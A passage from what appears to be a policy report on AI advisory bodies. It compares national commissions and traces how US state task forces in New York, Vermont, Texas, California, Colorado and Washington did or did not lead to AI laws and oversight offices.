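| US National Security Commission on AI | None over AI developers | No permanent team; some former staff and members joined the government | Classified briefings, which ended in 2021 | None of its own; Congress authorised some research |
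| Britain's AI Council | None | None | None | None |
| Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Yes, if companies agree | About £66 million a year in 2025, without protection in law |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | None | None of its own | No right to demand it | None that it controls |
| US House task force | None as a group | None; members kept what they had learned | None | None |
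| UN advisory body and scientific panel | None | 40 part-time experts, with UN support | None | Depends on UN members |

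## What US state AI task forces led to

More than 20 American states created groups to study AI within a few years of each other. Their legislatures work in similar ways and most of the groups had similar jobs, so the states offer a rough comparison for national governments. New York, Vermont, Texas, California, Colorado and Washington have some of the clearest histories. Five of these six states passed an AI law after appointing an advisory body, but only Vermont's task force led to a new state office with its own director.

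### Who sits on state bodies, and for how long

The Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research group, reviewed 16 bills and resolutions from 2025 and found that most of the advisory bodies in them combined legislators, executive officials and outside experts. The bodies would usually last 12 to 24 months, and the longest would last four years. All of them could study AI and make recommendations, but none could make rules or enforce them.

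Many of these bodies were never created. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) and its review show that by February 2026 at least four of the 16 measures had become law, in Guam, Maryland, Mississippi and West Virginia, and at least six had failed. Kansas legislators considered a task force in 2026, but the bill never got out of committee.

The bodies that states did create by law differ in ways that could affect their advice. Mississippi gave votes to two legislators and five state officials, while company representatives can be only non-voting members, as on American drug committees. Maryland gave seats to several industries and to consumer and civil rights groups. It also asked what authority the attorney general's consumer protection division should have to enforce rules on AI, which is directly a question of oversight capacity.

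Guam's task force has the most demanding deadlines. It must submit a preliminary regulatory framework within a year of its first meeting and a final one within 20 months. It dissolves after 24 months, so its members will have at least four months to explain their proposals to legislators. If they want more time, they must justify it in writing and get the legislature's approval.

Other states have extended temporary bodies more casually. West Virginia's legislators gave their task force until July 2027 and told it to look for economic opportunities in AI, according to Government Technology's *States Weigh Legislation to Establish, Preserve AI Oversight*. Illinois's task force delivered its required report in December 2024, and legislators then considered letting it meet as often as it needed. An extension keeps experienced members together but doesn't give them power to examine an AI system.

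### New York's missing report

In July 2019 a New York bill (New York State Assembly, *NY A01746*, 2019) created a temporary 13-member commission to study how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. The commission was due to report by the end of 2020. Vanian (2019), in *How State Politics Is Playing a Huge Role in Artificial Intelligence*, grouped New York with Vermont, Alabama and Washington as states taking an early interest.

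New York's commission probably never produced a report. Senator Diane Savino sponsored the Senate's version of the bill creating it and chaired the chamber's technology committee, so she had every reason to publicise one. The New York State Senate's *2019 internet and technology committee annual report* (2019) lists the commission as the committee's only bill that year to pass both houses. But the New York State Senate's *2020 Annual Report* (2020) on the committee's work, dated 31 December, doesn't mention the commission. Neither does the committee's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), although it describes a new task force on cyberbullying.

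In 2023 New York legislators passed a bill to create another commission on the same subject, which suggests that the first one never produced a report, though a report could have gone unnoticed. The pandemic reached New York about eight months after the bill creating the first commission became law, and may explain the apparent lack of a report.

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the 2023 bill, citing cost. She rejected 32 study bills together, according to City & State's *On commissions and task forces, Hochul again issues dozens of vetoes* (2023). She may also have objected to her limited control over the commission. New York governors tend to dislike studies by bodies they don't direct, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Kathy Hochul Vetoes Bill Forming AI Study Commission* (2023), and Hochul would have chosen only five of the 13 members under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6402*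 (2023).

In March 2026 she announced her own group, the FutureWorks Commission, which will advise her on AI in the workplace. Its members will include AI experts, business leaders and worker advocates (City & State, 2026).

Legislators have kept trying to revive the older commission. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6301* (2025) lists the same eight subjects as the 2023 bill, from legal liability to the use of AI in weapons, although the technology had changed a great deal since then. The Assembly passed its version in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3361*.

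New York regulated AI without a study commission. In December 2025 Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most powerful models and provides for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that office hires people who understand those models, New York will have built more oversight capacity than most states that set up commissions.

### Vermont's four-year route to an office

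Vermont's legislature created its AI task force in May 2018. In a January 2020 report, the members recommended a permanent AI commission and a code of ethics. In May 2022, the legislature set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence in the state's technology agency and a new advisory council.

Vermont's task force asked for a permanent commission, which would have given more advice. The legislature went further and created a division, with a director, to review the AI systems that the state government builds, buys or uses on a continuing basis. The state also keeps an inventory of its automated systems.

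The task force probably deserves some of the credit. Representative Brian Cina, a member, sponsored the bill that became the 2022 law, so the idea had an advocate in the legislature after the task force closed. The division can find out what an agency's software does, but it has no power over private AI companies and can't make a developer hand over its safety tests.

Four years is a long time to wait for an office with such limited duties, and a state can create one much faster. According to MultiState, a committee of Utah's legislature heard a presentation on AI in state government in June 2023. MultiState lists no separate Utah task force. In March 2024, Utah enacted a law creating an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office is partly there to promote AI, since it can also offer companies temporary relief from some rules while they test new products.

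### Texas: from one council to another

In June 2023, Texas created an advisory council on AI in state government. The council had to consider whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI and review the lists of automated systems that agencies had to submit. It therefore had information from the start that New York City had refused to give its advisers.

Two years later, in June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who had sponsored the bill that created the council, was already preparing a package of AI legislation for the next session by late 2023, according to MultiState. The council may have helped him refine his ideas, but he didn't need its report to decide to legislate.

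The council studied the government's own systems, while the 2025 act also covers private companies. The council's work is easier to connect to a second law that year, which ordered a code of ethics for AI in government.

Capriglione's first draft of the Texas act would have put broad duties on companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The final version dropped most of those duties. It prohibits some intentional misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm, and lets the attorney general seek penalties. It also created another advisory council, which can't make binding rules, rather than a technical team.

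### California: a veto, a report and a narrower law

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire independent auditors every year, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The same day, he announced that several experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, would help California develop a different approach.

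This was displacement, since California got advisers instead of a binding rule and a permanent body. But Newsom also argued that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and paid too little attention to how risky their uses were. He might well have vetoed it even without experts to announce.

The experts' working group published its final report in June 2025. The group did not endorse a bill, but its main recommendations were more openness about how companies manage risk, independent assessments of their models, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

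Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a short statement of intent. At the end of February he added provisions on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, within weeks of the final report, he added requirements for companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The timing is good evidence that the report influenced the bill. But SB 1047 had contained similar requirements, so the working group's main effect was probably to make them easier to support.

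California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law largely follows the working group's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but not on independent assessment. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any, and the law does not give outside researchers the legal protection the working group recommended. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

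California gained oversight capacity in two ways. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, information that outsiders would not otherwise see.

The law did not create an AI agency or a team to test models. Both offices have staff but also many other duties, and their officials can't check a company's summary without technical help. SB 1047's board might have provided some of that help, although it too would have needed money and expert staff.

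The veto delayed binding rules by about a year, from January 2025, when SB 1047's first duties would have begun, to January 2026, when SB 53's did. In return, California got a law the governor would sign. Whether that was a good trade depends mostly on how much the audits and board that SB 53 left out would have achieved.

### Colorado: the law first, the study afterwards

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators created a task force to suggest changes.

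In its February 2025 report, the task force sorted the disputed parts of the law by how close members were to agreement. They were close on some details but firmly divided on central questions, including whether to keep the duty of reasonable care. A bill to amend the law failed that May. In August, legislators moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026 in a special session.

The original law never took effect. Polis convened a second group, which published a proposed replacement in March 2026, and in May he signed a narrower law that is due to start in January 2027. Binding rules are now due 11 months later than originally planned, and they are weaker.

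Companies and the governor had objected to the law from the beginning, and legislators would probably have fought over it anyway, so the first task force does not deserve all the blame. Its report at least showed legislators what the dispute was about. The second group had more effect because it wrote a draft that legislators could pass.

Colorado's experience weakens the case for passing a law now and improving it later. That strategy prevents harm only if the first law takes effect while people study it. Colorado gave companies almost two years to prepare, which also gave them time to lobby for a different law. A short law that took effect quickly, such as a duty to report serious incidents, would have been harder to undo before anyone had tried it.

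### Washington's 11 recommendations

Washington's task force left unusually detailed records. The Washington State Legislature created it in 2024, at the attorney general's request, through *Washington S 5838 (Artificial Intelligence Task Force)*. Under that law, legislative leaders chose four of the 19 members and the attorney general appointed the rest, who had to have experience in technology policy. His office also ran the task force and supplied its chair.

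Four members held industry seats, representing software companies and the technology, retail and hospitality industries. Another member, whom the Washington State Office of the Attorney General lists as representing the LGBTQ+ community, was a senior director at the software company Salesforce. That is not improper, but a count of industry seats alone would leave this member out.

The subcommittees of Washington's AI task force held more than 75 meetings, and the task force sent draft recommendations to more than 300 interested people and groups. It published its final report on 1 July 2026. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026) said that the task force had made 11 recommendations, and that legislators had introduced bills on eight of them and enacted four "in whole or in part".

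*Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026) tracks what happened to each one. Brewer lobbies for insurance agents, and some of the failed bills would have affected their industry, but her count matches the attorney general's.

| Result by August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Enacted | Rules for companion chatbots; a ban on health insurers denying care on the basis of AI alone; a change to the law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
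| Enacted in part | Disclosure of AI use by police, but only for licence plate readers |
| Proposed in the legislature but not passed | Governance rules for high-risk AI; disclosure of training data; grants for AI innovation; guidelines for AI at work |
| No bill | A permanent advisory body; more AI and science education in schools; formal adoption of federal ethical principles for AI |

The 36% rate is too high because one of the four laws it counts, on companion chatbots, had already passed when members voted on 24 April 2026 to recommend regulating them. The task force's earlier discussions might still have helped that law pass. Without that recommendation, the rate is three out of ten, and one of those three laws covers only licence plate readers.

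The laws that passed deal with specific practices that are easy to explain to voters. The proposals that would have affected the most companies failed. One failed bill, much like Colorado's original law, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. It would have let courts order a company to change its behaviour, but not to pay damages.

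Task force members sponsored two of these bills, but both stalled. Senator Marko Liias introduced a bill on high-risk AI, and Representative Clyde Shavers sponsored the one on training data. Shavers got a different bill passed, on detecting and disclosing AI-generated content, but the task force had not recommended it. Representative Cindy Ryu, who sponsored the House bill on high-risk AI, has left the House to run for the Senate, so supporters there may need a new sponsor in 2027.

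### Why Washington chose more advice

The legislature asked the task force to consider whether a standing body should continue its work. At the April meeting, members voted for a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology, the attorney general's office confirmed.

Mary Joyce, the founder of a policy consultancy, told the meeting that turning a proposed oversight body into an advisory one was "watering down the power of that body", according to Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026). Citizen Portal's *Task force backs a permanent advisory body to monitor AI* reports that members who preferred an advisory body pointed out that the state's technology agency already did related work. That is a reasonable objection to creating a second agency to oversee the government's own AI, but a weaker objection to creating one to oversee private companies, which a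 state technology agency doesn't regulate.

Members rejected three other proposals at the same meeting. Citizen Portal gives these results:

| Proposal | Yes | No | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice to unions before major changes involving generative AI | 8 | 9 | Cost and the burden on employers |
| Guidance on data centres, with possible protection for electricity customers | 6 | 10 | Outside the task force's remit; other state bodies were better placed to handle it |
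| Stronger bargaining rights over AI for public employees | 3 | 12 | Cost and conflict with managers' rights |

These tallies need some caution because they come from Citizen Portal, which uses AI to summarise public meetings. Its summary gives the wrong day of the week and ends by implying that the advisory body already exists. The attorney general's statement confirms the two recommendations that passed but doesn't mention the three that failed.

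If the tallies are right, one member's vote decided the proposal on notice to unions. The task force had one seat for organised labour and four for industry. The attorney general could have changed the result by appointing one more union official in place of an opponent. But the bargaining proposal lost so heavily that many members from outside industry must have voted against it or not voted.

By August 2026 nobody had introduced a bill for the permanent advisory body, and the legislature's next regular session starts in January 2027. So far, Washington has several new laws and a good deal of research, including a survey of workers and a review of existing AI law, but no new AI office.

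### What six states can show

The table compares the six histories. For Colorado, it counts from the first task force to the law that replaced the original.

| State | Advisory body created | What followed | Months | Was legislation already under way? | New office with staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | May 2018 | AI division, May 2022 | 48 | No | Yes, for the government's own AI |
| New York | July 2019 | Probably no report | None | No | Not from the commission |
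| Texas | June 2023 | AI governance act, June 2025 | 24 | The sponsor was preparing bills within months | No, but a second advisory council |
| Washington | Early 2024 | Four laws, 2026 | About 24 | No, legislators filed the bills later | No |
| Colorado | Mid-2024 | Narrower law, May 2026 | About 23 | The original law had just passed | No |
| California | September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | 12 | Newsom had just vetoed a stronger bill | No |

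Six cases, with one new office among them, are too few to estimate reliably how often task forces produce one. Even if these states were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4% to 64%. The sample isn't random, because these states attract attention for being large, acting early or passing a prominent law. Researchers are much less likely to study a task force that published a short report in 2024 and then stopped work, so the sample probably makes task forces look more productive than they are.

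In California, a bill gained specific provisions just after a report recommended them. In Texas and Washington, some laws that look like results of an advisory body had begun separately or had already passed. Checking only whether a law followed a task force would count all three states as equal successes, so the order of events is more informative than the number of laws.

California, Texas and Colorado also ended up with narrower laws than their sponsors had first proposed. Advisory bodies might contribute to this by giving opponents time to organise, but waiting for the council can't explain the narrowing in Texas, where Capriglione filed his first draft near the end of the council's term and narrowed it afterwards. Opposition from companies and governors could have narrowed the laws in all three states without any advisers.

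The bills in the Kansas Health Institute's review could support a better test of whether task forces build oversight capacity. Maryland, Mississippi and West Virginia enacted their measures in 2025, while similar bills failed in Connecticut, Kentucky, Missouri and Virginia. Some failed only because the session ended, which says less about a state's interest in regulating AI than a vote against the bill would. In 2028 researchers could check which of these states had an AI office, how many people it employed and whether it could demand information from companies. Seven states is a small sample, and some may create a task force in another way before then, but the comparison would include states that tried to appoint advisers and failed.
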